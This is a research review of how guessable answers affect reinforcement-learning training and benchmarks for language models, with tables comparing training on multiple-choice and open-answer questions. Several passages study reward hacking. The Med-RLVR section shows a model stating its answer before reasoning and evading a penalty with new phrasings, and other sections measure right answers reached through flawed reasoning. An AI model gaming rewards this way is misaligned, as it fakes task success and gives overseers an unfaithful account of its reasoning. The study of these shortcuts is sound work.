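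In *Teaching LLM to Reason*, Bao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the outputs of algorithms from a description of the task. They applied a fixed cut-off, removing tasks with eight or fewer potential answers, and then removed any remaining tasks that a second language model voted easy to guess. A task with nine equally likely answers passes the cut-off with a guess rate of 11 per cent, more than twenty times Wang and colleagues' threshold for calling an answer bounded. The cut-off also ignores how common each answer is. A task with hundreds of possible outputs would pass it even if "−1", meaning "impossible", were right half the time, and only the vote could catch it.

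These accounts are good evidence that several teams consider guessing harmful enough to discard training data over it, but they don't show how large the harm is or whether the filters reduce it. Reflection applied its guessability filter alongside filters for difficulty, ambiguity and wrong answer keys, so we can't tell from Beam's final performance what any one filter contributed.

The claim that answer-only rewards teach models to guess is partly conjecture. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, proposes that these rewards encourage a model to guess an answer and then check it, because a guess might earn a reward and giving up never does. The study makes no causal claim and suggests a controlled training experiment as the next step. If its reasoning is right, filtering out guessable questions can weaken this incentive but not remove it, since even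 a 1 per cent chance of guessing correctly gives a stuck model some reason to guess.

### Rewriting multiple-choice questions

Removing every multiple-choice question can discard a lot of otherwise useful material. For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) assembled about 640,000 mathematics problems from public datasets, and their filters flagged 117,018 as multiple-choice, 5,375 as yes-or-no and 949 as true-or-false. They removed all three kinds because the answers are easy to guess. More than four-fifths of the multiple-choice questions came from Chinese school exams.

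Albalak and colleagues then recovered some of the multiple-choice questions by rewriting them. A language model extracted the important details from each question and planned how to ask it without options. After the rewriting, the model judged whether the new version had lost or changed any information and whether it still had so few possible answers that it was effectively multiple-choice. A final step checked that the process had worked. This produced 88,983 questions. The team kept those that at least one of two Llama models could solve at least once, dropped those that the smaller model always solved, and applied their other filters again. The final set had 47,010 questions, about 40 per cent of the number they had flagged.

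An answer can still be easy to guess after the options are removed. One sample problem in *Big-Math* asks for the limit of a sum, and the answer is 1. The problem counts as open-ended under Albalak and colleagues' rules, but 1 is one of the frequent answers that Reflection's filter targets.

Another of their rules may favour guessable questions. To screen out wrong keys, Albalak and colleagues kept a problem from several of their sources only if either of two models matched the key at least once, and they gave the smaller Llama model 64 tries at each. If a problem is beyond both models and its answer is a long expression, they will almost certainly never match it, and the rule removes the problem. But if the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10 and the smaller model guesses blindly among those 21 numbers, it has about a 96 per cent chance of matching the key at least once. Among the hardest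 problems, the rule therefore tends to keep those with guessable answers, and it can keep problems with wrong keys for the same reason.

*FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used conversion to train a financial model at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Much of the material came from professional exams, and the researchers regarded guessing among the options as a form of reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite the questions without options. This made the answers harder to guess, and it also enlarged the training set because one original could produce several new questions, each based on a different option. The final set had 32,000 questions.

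ByteDance made the same change in a training set of 100,000 science and mathematics problems for its reasoning model *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), turning multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones "to eliminate the possibility of guessing". Testing whether a model learns to reason better as a result requires training experiments that compare the two formats.

### Whole-number answers

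The ByteDance team also modified some mathematics problems so that the answers would be whole numbers whenever possible. This may make guessing easier, but it makes checking more reliable. *DAPO* (2025), which introduces a modified version of GRPO, explains that rules for comparing formulas are hard to write and prone to error. Its developers therefore selected or rewrote 17,000 problems to have whole-number answers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c.

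For example, the larger solution of x² − 3x + 1 = 0 is (3 + √5)/2, so the converted answer is 3 + 5 + 2, or 10. A solver who swaps the 3 and the 5 and gets (5 + √3)/2 also arrives at 10 and earns the full reward. A conversion like this can't make the best single guess less likely to succeed, because anyone who can guess the expression can also work out the sum, and many expressions have the same sum.

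The effect on blind guessing is probably small, though. Algebraic expressions make up 20.9 per cent of the MATH answers that Wang and colleagues counted. If all of them became whole numbers from −100 to 100, the average guess rate would rise from about 1.5 to 1.6 per cent. With whole numbers from −10 to 10, it would rise to about 2.5 per cent. By comparison, the least reliable of the four mathematics checkers in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected almost half of the answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Converting answers to whole numbers therefore seems reasonable for developers who rely on simple rules to compare answers, as long as the resulting numbers aren't all small.

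### Benchmark rules against guessing

Benchmark writers need far fewer questions than developers of training sets, so they can design each one to have an answer that is hard to guess. ByteDance's BeyondAIME is a set of 100 competition-style problems. Its answers are whole numbers with no fixed range, and none is a trivial value, such as a number that appears in the question.

The research group Epoch AI describes the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics, as "guessproof", with less than a 1 per cent chance of guessing correctly without the mathematical work. The answers are large numbers or complex objects such as matrices. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes recollections of writing problems for the benchmark, gives a stricter rule, that the answer must be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, and mentions one answer of about 70 digits. Because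 a program can check such answers, the benchmark can include hundreds of problems without anyone having to read a proof.

A long answer makes a blind guess hopeless, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. According to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, FrontierMath's creators found that on one problem a model had answered correctly, a few simple simulations were enough to make accurate guesses without deeper understanding. The creators argued that such strategies must fail on most of the problems because the models' overall accuracy was so low, with a best result of about 2 per cent at the launch in 2024. That argument was sound at the time, but it becomes weaker as scores rise, because a high score could include more successful shortcuts.

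Wrong answer keys have been a larger documented problem for FrontierMath than guessing. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 version corrected 135 of the 350 problems across the benchmark's four tiers and removed another 12, so the changes affected 42 per cent of the problems. Requiring long answers does not prevent such errors.

The rule about answers also limits what FrontierMath can test, because it excludes problems whose main difficulty is finding a proof. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, suggests that models do better on the benchmark than in its author's own tests mainly because the benchmark uses only problems with a short, concrete answer.

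Even experts find it hard to write questions with unguessable answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions. The guidelines required each answer to be "unguessable", meaning that a reader who hadn't worked out any details should have no realistic chance of getting it right, even with several guesses. Stump and colleagues acknowledge that several questions still had very few possible answers and were rather easy to guess.

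These questions matter more when models get many tries. In one stage of the evaluation, three models each attempted every question 20 times, and a model was counted as solving a question if any of its attempts was right. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions, but for 19 of them no more than three of its 20 attempts were right. These 19 successes may be a mix of sound solutions and lucky guesses. Even with a guess rate of 1 per cent, the limit that FrontierMath sets, there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one correct guess in the three models' 60 attempts at a question.

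The same ambiguity affects the choice of which questions to keep. For *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that a model could answer only by searching the web, so they first tested 500 candidates on seven models without internet access. For 121 of them, at least one model answered correctly. They removed the 54 that two or more models got right. They also removed 23 that only one model got right, because the answers were highly specific, such as a precise number, which made luck an unlikely explanation.

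The other 44 stayed in the benchmark because the single success might have been a lucky guess, such as naming the right city in Indonesia. This avoids discarding a hard question over one lucky answer, but it also keeps questions that a model may be able to guess. Muennighoff and colleagues instead used a filter that removes a question after a single correct guess.

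## Training experiments that change the answer options

The most direct way to measure how much guessing harms training is to train a model on the same questions with different answer options. Guo and colleagues did this with 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, setting aside 1,413 of them for testing. To make versions that are easier to guess, they kept the right answer and randomly chose one, three, five or seven of the nine wrong ones. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B (Llama and Qwen below) on each version and tested every trained model on every version.

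They trained with a modified version of GRPO, using eight rollouts per question. To compute the advantage, it compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. The experiments therefore measure the effect of lucky rewards without the full extra weight that standard GRPO gives to rare ones.

### Two options against ten

| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Llama, average of all five tests | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 10-option test | Qwen, average of all five tests |
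|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 | 63.1 | 77.6 | 46.7 | 58.9 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 56.2 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 48.6 | 59.2 |
| 6 | 79.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 49.7 | 59.1 |
| 8 | 76.8 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 48.4 | 57.2 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 50.1 | 58.8 |

Fewer options make a test easier, so the scores are comparable only within a column. Llama scored highest on each of the five tests after training with the same number of options as the test, and Qwen did so on three of the five. On the ten-option test, Llama scored 6.2 points lower and Qwen 3.4 points lower after two-option training than after ten-option training. On the two-option test, Llama scored 3.3 points lower and Qwen 8.9 points lower after ten-option training than after two-option training.

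Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate the importance of the number of options, and that matching the number used in the test matters more. The averages support their conclusion from four options upwards, where neither model improves steadily as options are added. Two-option training is clearly worse for Llama. It also gives Qwen its lowest scores on the eight- and ten-option tests, but a very high score on the two-option test offsets these in the average.

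A fairer check compares training sets whose option counts are equally far from the test's. On the six-option test, for example, ten-option training beat two-option training by 2.8 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. There are four such pairs for each model, and training with more options scored higher in seven of the eight. Most of the margins are small, though, and with 1,413 test questions the standard error of a single score is about 1.3 points. The number of options therefore seems to matter mainly when it is small. That fits the signal factor from the theory of noisy rewards, which under blind guessing rises more between two and four options than between four and ten.

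Two-option training may lower scores on the ten-option test partly by teaching models to favor the letters A and B, which loses points even if they reason as well as before. Guo and colleagues spread the right answers evenly over the letters A to J in the ten-option test and counted which letters the models picked. Both models chose A and B too often after two-option training, but their choices were close to even after ten-option training.

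The researchers also tried to repair the mismatch. They cut the training questions to two options, had the model write eight more wrong ones, and trained it on the result. Llama's score on the ten-option test rose from 52.4 to 56.1, recovering about 60 per cent of the loss. Qwen's rose from 46.7 to 50.7, slightly above its score with the original ten options. Having a much larger model write the extra options made almost no difference, so the gain probably doesn't come from knowledge passed on by the model that writes them. Guo and colleagues attribute the gain to the matching format, but the extra options also lower the guess rate, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

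A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, showed the same pattern. Two-option training raised its two-option test score from 81.9 to 86.1 but its ten-option score only from 62.6 to 62.9. Ten-option training raised the ten-option score to 67.9. For developers who don't know what format their model will be given, a training set with equal shares of all five versions is a reasonable default. Training on this mix brought both small models to within half a point of their best average.

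### Weak distractors

To separate elimination from blind picking, Guo and colleagues gave every question two options and varied only the distractor. They measured a distractor's strength by sampling eight responses to the ten-option question and calculating the share of wrong responses that chose it. They then trained the models on questions with the weakest distractor, a random one, or the strongest, and evaluated them on the ten-option test.

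| Distractor in two-option training | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| Random | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Strongest for the model itself | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model | 51.1 | 46.4 |
| All nine original distractors | 58.6 | 50.1 |

A blind pick succeeds half the time in each of the first four rows, so blind picking can't explain the differences between them. Llama scored 3.1 points lower with the weakest distractors than with random ones, and Qwen scored 6.8 points lower. This is good evidence that options a model can easily discard do harm.

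The evidence that strong distractors help is much weaker. They beat random ones by only 0.8 and 0.3 points, and distractors that were strong for DeepSeek did slightly worse than random ones. Guo and colleagues' best two-option runs scored 5.4 and 3.1 points below ten-option training, although they write that strong distractors make training effective even with two options.

The "weakest" setting is also more extreme than it sounds, because eight responses can choose at most eight of the nine distractors, so at least one distractor always has a strength of zero. The model therefore trained on pairs in which it had never picked the wrong option. The share of questions it answered correctly in all eight rollouts rose quickly, which left less and less training signal. A shortage of signal would mostly leave a model where it started, whereas a habit of answering without working through the problem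 could make it worse. The model's responses also became shorter, which suggests that this habit played a part, but the scores alone don't show how large a part.

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) watched such a habit develop while training Qwen2.5-3B on questions from the American medical licensing exam, most of which had five or more options. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for a response in the wrong format. At first the model's reasoning became better organised. Then the model began to state the answer first, for example "The correct answer is C", and explain the choice afterwards. A language model writes its words in order, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have helped to find it.

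Zhang and colleagues tried penalising this, but the model found other phrasings that stated the answer early. Later it wrote out its steps before the section reserved for reasoning, and finally moved them back inside, though it still took the shortcut on some questions. They saw similar behaviour in a 7B model and suspect that listing the options causes it, because they had not heard of it in mathematics or coding. They didn't test this by training on the same questions without options. The model still learned something useful despite the shortcut, scoring about 8 points higher on the health questions in MMLU-Pro than a copy trained to give the same exam answers without reasoning.

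*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that ordinary GRPO made answers to multiple-choice questions about images and video more accurate, but the written reasoning agreed with the chosen option less often than before.

The spurious-reward rates that Guo and colleagues measured, 24.1 per cent with two options and 9.5 per cent with ten, help to show how much of this is blind guessing. Suppose the models correctly answered 75 per cent of the two-option questions and 50 per cent of the ten-option questions, roughly in line with their test scores, and that sound reasoning always led to the right option. Then about 49 per cent of the two-option responses and 60 per cent of the ten-option responses used flawed reasoning. Flawed reasoning led to the right option 49 per cent of the time with two options, close to the 50 per cent expected from blind guessing, and 16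 per cent of the time with ten, above the expected 10 per cent.

On the same assumptions, about a third of all rewards went to responses with flawed reasoning when there were two options, and a fifth when there were ten. The absolute rates are less certain than the drop between them because they depend on how strictly the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, assessed the reasoning. The drop is far larger than sampling error in 400 pairs of responses.

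### Iterative Distractor Curation

If weak distractors do the damage, developers can replace them and keep the multiple-choice format. Guo and colleagues call their procedure for this Iterative Distractor Curation, or IDC. It leaves the question and the right answer alone and works on the wrong options in four steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model that will be trained, asking for a letter without any reasoning. Keep each distractor that the model picks at least once.
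2. Have a generator model write new wrong options for the empty places. Discard any that mean the same as the right answer, test the rest in the same way, and keep those that the model picks at least once.
3. When all the places are full, write one new option per round. Swap it for the weakest distractor if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers.
4. After seven rounds, look back over all the versions and take those with the most working distractors. Among these, choose the one that the model answers correctly least often.

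One question in their training set describes a man who becomes dizzy five days after treatment for a heart attack, and asks which heart murmur a doctor would expect to hear. With the original options, the model answered correctly every time. Two rounds of writing produced three incorrect options that the model sometimes chose, and later rounds replaced two of them with more effective ones. The generator can write such options without understanding the question. Its explanation of one new option attributed the correct murmur to a leaking mitral valve, although the signs in the question point to a hole between the heart's lower chambers.

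Checking whether the model picks the distractors matters more than which generator writes them. Rewriting all the distractors once, without this check, gave worse results than the repeated rounds. Stronger generators brought no consistent advantage, and Llama did best with distractors it wrote itself. The whole procedure took about an hour and a half on eight GPUs, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training that followed.

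IDC risks adding a second correct answer to a question, because an option that the model tends to choose may be correct. In a check of 5,000 questions, the generator proposed an option equivalent to the correct answer for 222 of them, such as "Vitamin B1" where the key was "Thiamine". The procedure caught these, but Guo and colleagues instruct the checking model to reject an option only if its meaning is identical to the key's. An option that is also correct but slightly broader or vaguer can therefore pass, and training would then penalize a correct answer. They don't report how often this happens, and a doctor would have to review the finished questions to find out.

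### Repairing the options or removing them

Developers who remove the options lose the distractors, including those that experts wrote to catch common mistakes. Guo and colleagues therefore compared IDC with three ways of converting the questions. All runs used the training questions from MedQA, a collection of licensing-exam questions that Zhang and colleagues also used. The scores are averages over five medical tests, one of which, PubMedQA, is also shown separately.

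| Training questions | Qwen, average | Llama, average | Qwen, PubMedQA | Llama, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.39 | 48.63 | 69.5 | 78.0 |
| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Options deleted from every question | 40.83 | 50.46 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| Options deleted, questions that need them dropped | 40.89 | 50.91 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Rewritten by a model without options | 40.36 | 50.49 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
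| Options improved by IDC | 42.62 | 51.90 | 74.0 | 77.6 |

IDC had the highest average for both models, beating the best conversion by 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama. It beat ordinary multiple-choice training by 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The paper's headline gain of 3.2 points is larger because it is measured against the untrained models.

Three repeated runs with different random seeds are meant to show that the gains are stable, but the baseline in that comparison looks wrong. The averages listed for ordinary multiple-choice training, 39.3 and 48.6, nearly match those of the untrained models in the table, so the repeats probably confirm only the gain over no training. However, IDC's average varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so luck in a single run is unlikely to explain its whole lead over the original options.

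The exception is PubMedQA, where Llama scored lower after IDC than after any other training, and slightly lower than with no training. Guo and colleagues attribute this to PubMedQA asking for a short answer instead of a letter, which favours models trained on converted questions, and to Llama's performance dropping more than Qwen's when the format changes. That is plausible, but Llama's six scores span only 1.2 points, so chance could also have produced the order.

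PubMedQA is also the only one of the five tests that doesn't list options, and its only answers are "yes", "no" and "maybe". None of the tests requires a model to produce an answer from a large answer space, which is what training on converted questions should improve most. The comparison therefore favours IDC. Even so, Llama did better when trained on converted questions than on the original multiple-choice ones. This holds on the four multiple-choice tests alone, although their format favoured the original questions. Training on converted questions gave averages of 43.4 to 44.0 on those tests, against 42.4 for the originals.

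*Nemotron-CrossThink* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for open answers in a much broader mix of subjects. Akter and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a set in which about half the questions were multiple-choice, then deleted the options and trained it again. The average score rose from 55.7 to 56.9 over all seven tests, and from 50.5 to 51.3 over the five general tests, most of which are multiple-choice. They attribute the gains to the loss of lucky guesses. However, more than half of the seven-test gain came from two mathematics tests, one of which has only 40 questions.

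Another experiment by Akter and colleagues shows how easily the checker can produce an effect of the same size. On a set made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, they compared rewarding the letter alone with rewarding the letter and the full text of the option. The model rewarded for the letter alone scored 1.2 points higher on average, although the options, and so the chance of guessing correctly, were the same. The checker looked for an exact match, so it rejected right answers with small differences in wording. Open answers are more likely to be wrongly rejected in this way, so they kept only those of ten words or fewer.

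In *SPICE* (2025), one copy of a model writes questions from documents and another learns to answer them. The results suggest that training with each answer format mostly prepares a model for tests in that format.

| Questions in training | Mathematics tests | General tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice only | 46.9 | 35.7 | 42.0 |
| Open-answer only | 52.5 | 31.8 | 43.7 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

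Most of the general tests are multiple-choice, while the mathematics tests mostly ask for an answer without listing options. Training on both kinds of question reduced scores only slightly on either group of tests and gave the best overall average. The two kinds of training question may also have differed in content, since the model wrote them separately.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, ran the kind of test that the medical comparison lacks, using a model that reads images. They rewrote 20,000 multiple-choice questions in open form and trained Qwen2.5-VL on them with GRPO. The model did as well on multiple-choice tests as models trained on multiple-choice questions, and about 6 points better on open-answer tests. A developer who wants a model to produce answers without being given options therefore has good reason to convert questions to open form, while one preparing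 a model for multiple-choice exams may do slightly better with improved options. It is unknown whether improved options would also close the gap on open-answer tests.

### How far ordinary multiple-choice training can go

Better distractors raise scores much less than a better training set-up does. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from the same Llama-3.1-8B model and trained it with GRPO on unaltered multiple-choice questions, rewarding only the right letter. The resulting model, AlphaMed, scored 76.2 on MedQA, up from 58.7. Guo and colleagues' model started at 59.1 and reached 62.1 with the original options and 66.1 with IDC. On MedXpertQA, a harder test of medical reasoning, AlphaMed scored 22.1 and the IDC model 19.3.

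AlphaMed's training set had about 9,000 extra questions from Indian medical entrance exams, but these can't explain most of the difference, because a pilot run with only 1,200 questions had already gained 15.5 points on MedQA. Differences in the training settings probably matter more, though neither experiment isolates them. IDC might add less to a run that already works this well. A 70B version of AlphaMed also improved, from 78.4 to 87.5 on MedQA. Answer-only rewards on multiple-choice questions can therefore make a model much better at medical exams, but these scores don't measure how often its reasoning was sound, and every test Liu, Wang and colleagues used was closed-form.

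One of their training sets, made up of yes-or-no questions that a program had generated from the abstracts of medical papers, did noticeably worse than the others. With 1,200 questions, the model averaged 55.7 over six tests, compared with 59.0 for the licensing-exam questions, and doubling the number of questions didn't help. Most of the learning was over within about 20 steps, because more and more groups of rollouts were all right or all wrong. *Beyond Distillation* attributes this to noisy and uninformative questions. The guess rate of one half is another possible cause, but the sets also differed in subject, length and quality, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Training on this set still raised the model's average well above its untrained 50.8.

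The largest experiment of this kind, *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026), made more than 700,000 multiple-choice questions from material that automatic checkers can't mark, such as mathematical proofs, textbook explanations and programs without tests. GPT-5 removed an important step from each text and wrote plausible wrong versions of it. The model in training then had to pick the original step.

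Lu and colleagues tested different answer formats on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had already had long reinforcement learning. With three options, most of the mathematics questions were too easy, because the model looked for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing step. With nine options, over 70 per cent of the questions produced both right and wrong answers in sixteen rollouts, and GRPO needs that mix for a training signal. Without options, the model failed every time on more than 83 per cent of the questions. Lu and colleagues attributed this mainly to the model ignoring the instruction to fill the gap and solving the whole problem from scratch. In this case, removing the options to prevent guessing would also have removed most of the training signal.

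Further training on the model's old data had almost stopped helping. With the new questions added, the same amount of computing raised its scores by 2.7 points in mathematics and 3.5 in science, compared with 0.6 and 0.1 on the old data alone. Most of the 15 tests were not multiple-choice, so the model hadn't just become better at choosing between options. But the experiment compared new questions with old ones the model had little left to learn from, so it doesn't show how much more the model would have learned from the same material in a form that was harder to guess. Lu and colleagues also scaled the rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group, which reduces the extra weight that standard GRPO gives to a rare lucky answer.

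## Training experiments that change the reward

Lu and colleagues changed the questions and the reward scaling together, so their results can't show what the scaling contributed. Other researchers have kept the questions fixed and changed only how much a correct answer counts.

### Discounting unlikely successes

Schumann and Riezler found that fine-tuning on correct responses helps a model most when the questions are moderately difficult for it. They measured difficulty by how many of the model's 32 sampled responses were correct, and used a separate copy of the model for each difficulty level. They trained each copy on 2,000 correct responses, one per question, so the amount of training can't explain the difference.

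The pattern held for algebra problems, medical exam questions and questions about social situations, although the best level of difficulty differed. A rare correct response is more likely to be a lucky guess, but the experiment can't show that luck is why a model learns less from it. Questions with few correct responses are also harder, and a model may learn little from a sound solution far above its level.

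Schumann and Riezler then built this pattern into reinforcement learning. They started from a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. They multiplied every advantage by the question's solvability, the estimated probability that the model does better on it than blind guessing. With five options and 32 rollouts, solvability is 0.6 per cent after one correct response and 80 per cent after eight. A lone correct response therefore gets about a hundredth of the weight of each correct response in a group with eight. Without the solvability factor, it would get about 30 per cent more weight than each of those eight.

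Llama 3 1B was trained on AQuA, which has five answer options per question, and was also tested on four- and six-option versions of MATH and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In the table, answer accuracy is the share of responses with the right answer. Process accuracy is the share of right answers whose reasoning a judge model, GPT-4.1, accepted.

| Test | Answer accuracy: untrained | Ordinary training | Solvability-weighted | Process accuracy: untrained | Ordinary training | Solvability-weighted |
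|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 41.9 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 47.0 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| MATH with options | 45.1 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 45.7 | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K with options | 55.6 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 66.0 | 71.2 | 73.5 |

The weighting raised process accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points and answer accuracy by less than one point. A significance test over three training runs per method supports both improvements, but it doesn't account for which 200 questions per test the judge used to assess the reasoning.

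Ordinary training raised answer accuracy on AQuA by 17 points, and if the judged responses are typical, sound reasoning accounts for all of that gain. This fits the theorem of Wen and colleagues that answer-only rewards favour sound reasoning on average. On MATH with options, answer accuracy also rose by about 17 points, but process accuracy hardly changed. By the same rough calculation, responses that were right despite flawed reasoning rose from about 24 to 34 per cent of the total, accounting for more than half of the gain. A developer who looked only at answer accuracy would have judged the two improvements equally good.

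Schumann and Riezler found a similar pattern when they trained Aya 8B, a model that reads images, to choose where or when someone took a photograph. The weighting raised process accuracy by about 5 points on each task and answer accuracy by about half a point. The evidence about reasoning is weaker here because they checked the judge against humans only on arithmetic word problems, where the two agreed on 97 per cent of 200 responses.

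The weighting also made the model less likely, during training on AQuA, to get a question right at least once in four tries. Schumann and Riezler explain that its answers had become more reliable but less varied. Some of the loss may be harmless, since four blind guesses among five options include the right one 59 per cent of the time, and a model that guesses less will lose some of those successes.

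Solvability can also help after training, when several responses agree on an answer and a second model scores them to pick the one most likely to be sound. Schumann and Riezler trained such a scorer on right and wrong answers, but set the target for each right answer to the question's solvability instead of 1. Across two Llama models and three tests, its picks were sound 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points more often than an ordinary scorer's. The ordinary scorer already provided most of the improvement over picking at random. For the 1B model on AQuA, a random pick was sound 47 per cent of the time, the ordinary scorer's pick 67.3 per cent and the solvability-weighted scorer's pick 70 per cent.

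### Equal weight for every correct answer

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term "spurious advantage", propose a simpler change. Their method, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout an advantage of 1, however many others in the group are correct. Each wrong rollout gets −n+/n−, where n+ and n− are the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts, so the advantages in the group sum to zero. If only one rollout in sixteen is correct, its advantage is 1 instead of the 3.87 that GRPO would give it.

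SignBalance multiplies both of GRPO's weights by √(n+/n−), so it keeps the balance between right and wrong responses to the same question and changes only how much each question counts. With sixteen rollouts, a question with one correct response counts about a quarter as much as under GRPO. A question with fifteen counts almost four times as much, and its single wrong response has a weight of −15. The method shifts emphasis from hard questions to easy ones, whether the rare successes on the hard ones were lucky or sound. Solvability weighting accounts for the number of possible answers, so it would barely change the weight of a rare success on an open-answer question.

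Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with several methods and compared the results on eight tests. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, is a useful comparison because it keeps GRPO's rule for weighting responses within a group.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-Math | 59.38 | 65.62 | 71.88 | 71.88 |
| AQuA | 31.89 | 29.53 | 36.22 | 35.43 |
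| MMLU, mathematics | 52.54 | 52.94 | 55.88 | 54.14 |
| AMC | 6.02 | 6.02 | 7.23 | 10.84 |
| MATH-500 | 48.40 | 56.60 | 55.40 | 53.60 |
| GSM8K | 47.23 | 49.89 | 48.82 | 49.66 |
| Minerva-Math | 8.46 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 8.46 |
| OlympiadBench | 10.25 | 7.07 | 8.48 | 8.83 |
| Average | 33.02 | 34.24 | 36.27 | 36.61 |

SignBalance beat GRPO by 6.3 points on SAT-Math and 5.9 on AQuA, but scored 3 points lower on MATH-500, where solvers must produce the answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO's extra weight on rare successes taught the model to guess. But DAPO, which keeps that extra weight, did as well as SignBalance on SAT-Math and better on AQuA and the MMLU questions. A developer could therefore fix whatever held GRPO back on these three tests without changing that weight.

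There was also little guessing for SignBalance to discourage. The training questions came from MATH, where blind guessing succeeds only about 1.5 per cent of the time on average. The untrained model solved about half of MATH-500, and at that success rate, lucky guesses would earn less than 2 per cent of the rewards. A proper test would use multiple-choice training questions, where lucky rewards are common.

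The size of the gains is also uncertain. The percentages imply that SAT-Math had 64 questions and AQuA 254, so SignBalance got four more questions right on the first and fifteen more on the second. It also got fifteen fewer right on MATH-500. For each method, Wang and colleagues reported the checkpoint, a saved version of the model, with the best average over the same eight tests. GRPO's score on AQuA was unusually low at that checkpoint. Figures in their appendix imply that GRPO averaged about 34.2 on that test over its last 30 checkpoints, only 1.3 points below SignBalance's reported score. Their plots show SignBalance ahead of GRPO on all three tests through most of training, so the choice of checkpoint probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but they report no repeated runs.

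Results on AMC, an American school contest, shouldn't count as evidence about guessing. AMC questions have five options, and Wang and colleagues list the contest among their tests with few possible answers. But GRPO scored 6 per cent, and blind guessing among five options would score about 20, so the graders must have used another format, most likely open numerical answers. SignBalance's gain of 4.8 points amounts to four questions out of 83.

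Wang and colleagues' examples of mistakes by the GRPO-trained model also suggest a cause other than guessing. In one, the model correctly found that the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself is 18,107, but chose option B when 18,107 was option C. Lucky guessing would instead produce the right letter despite bad reasoning. A model trained on open-answer problems may have had too little recent practice matching its results to letters.

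In a second experiment, with the larger Qwen2.5-3B, SignBalance beat GRPO on all eight tests, by 1 point on average, and gained 0.8 points on MATH-500, where it had lost in the first experiment. These results make SignBalance look more useful but the explanation for its gains less convincing, because most of the tests ask for open answers, where Wang and colleagues expect lucky guesses to matter little.

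Both methods judge a response by its answer and its group's success rate. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model also judges the reasoning, and the reward depends on the first mistake. In mathematics training, the teacher agreed with the answer checker on 85 to 90 per cent of responses but rejected a noticeable share of those the checker had accepted.

### Rewards that are wrong at random

Researchers can also estimate the harm of lucky rewards by deliberately adding wrong ones. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a random share of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned a reward and right ones didn't. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent with 40 per cent of the questions reversed, compared with 75.85 per cent when all the rewards were correct.

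Reversing 40 per cent of rewards weakens the signal far more than blind guessing on yes-or-no questions does. It leaves a signal factor of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for guessing, on a scale where a perfect verifier scores 1 and a useless one 0. The result therefore suggests that a model can learn well despite many lucky rewards, as long as they occur at random.

Other results in Gupta and Joshi's review are less reassuring. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for only 30 per cent of the questions, although the signal factor of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. In code generation, Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 10 per cent of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing the rewards for up to 15 per cent of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. Lucky guesses also affect individual responses, so the first result is probably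 the better guide to their effect. However, reversal also penalises correct responses, which guessing doesn't.

A wrong answer key does more harm if the model tends to make the same mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong key affects training only if the model can produce a response that matches it. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Zhu and Kang took their wrong keys from the model's own errors. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10 per cent of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. A small answer space makes a match much more likely. A model that picks blindly among four options will match a wrong letter in a quarter of its rollouts, but a model that has to write an expression may never produce the particular wrong one in the key.

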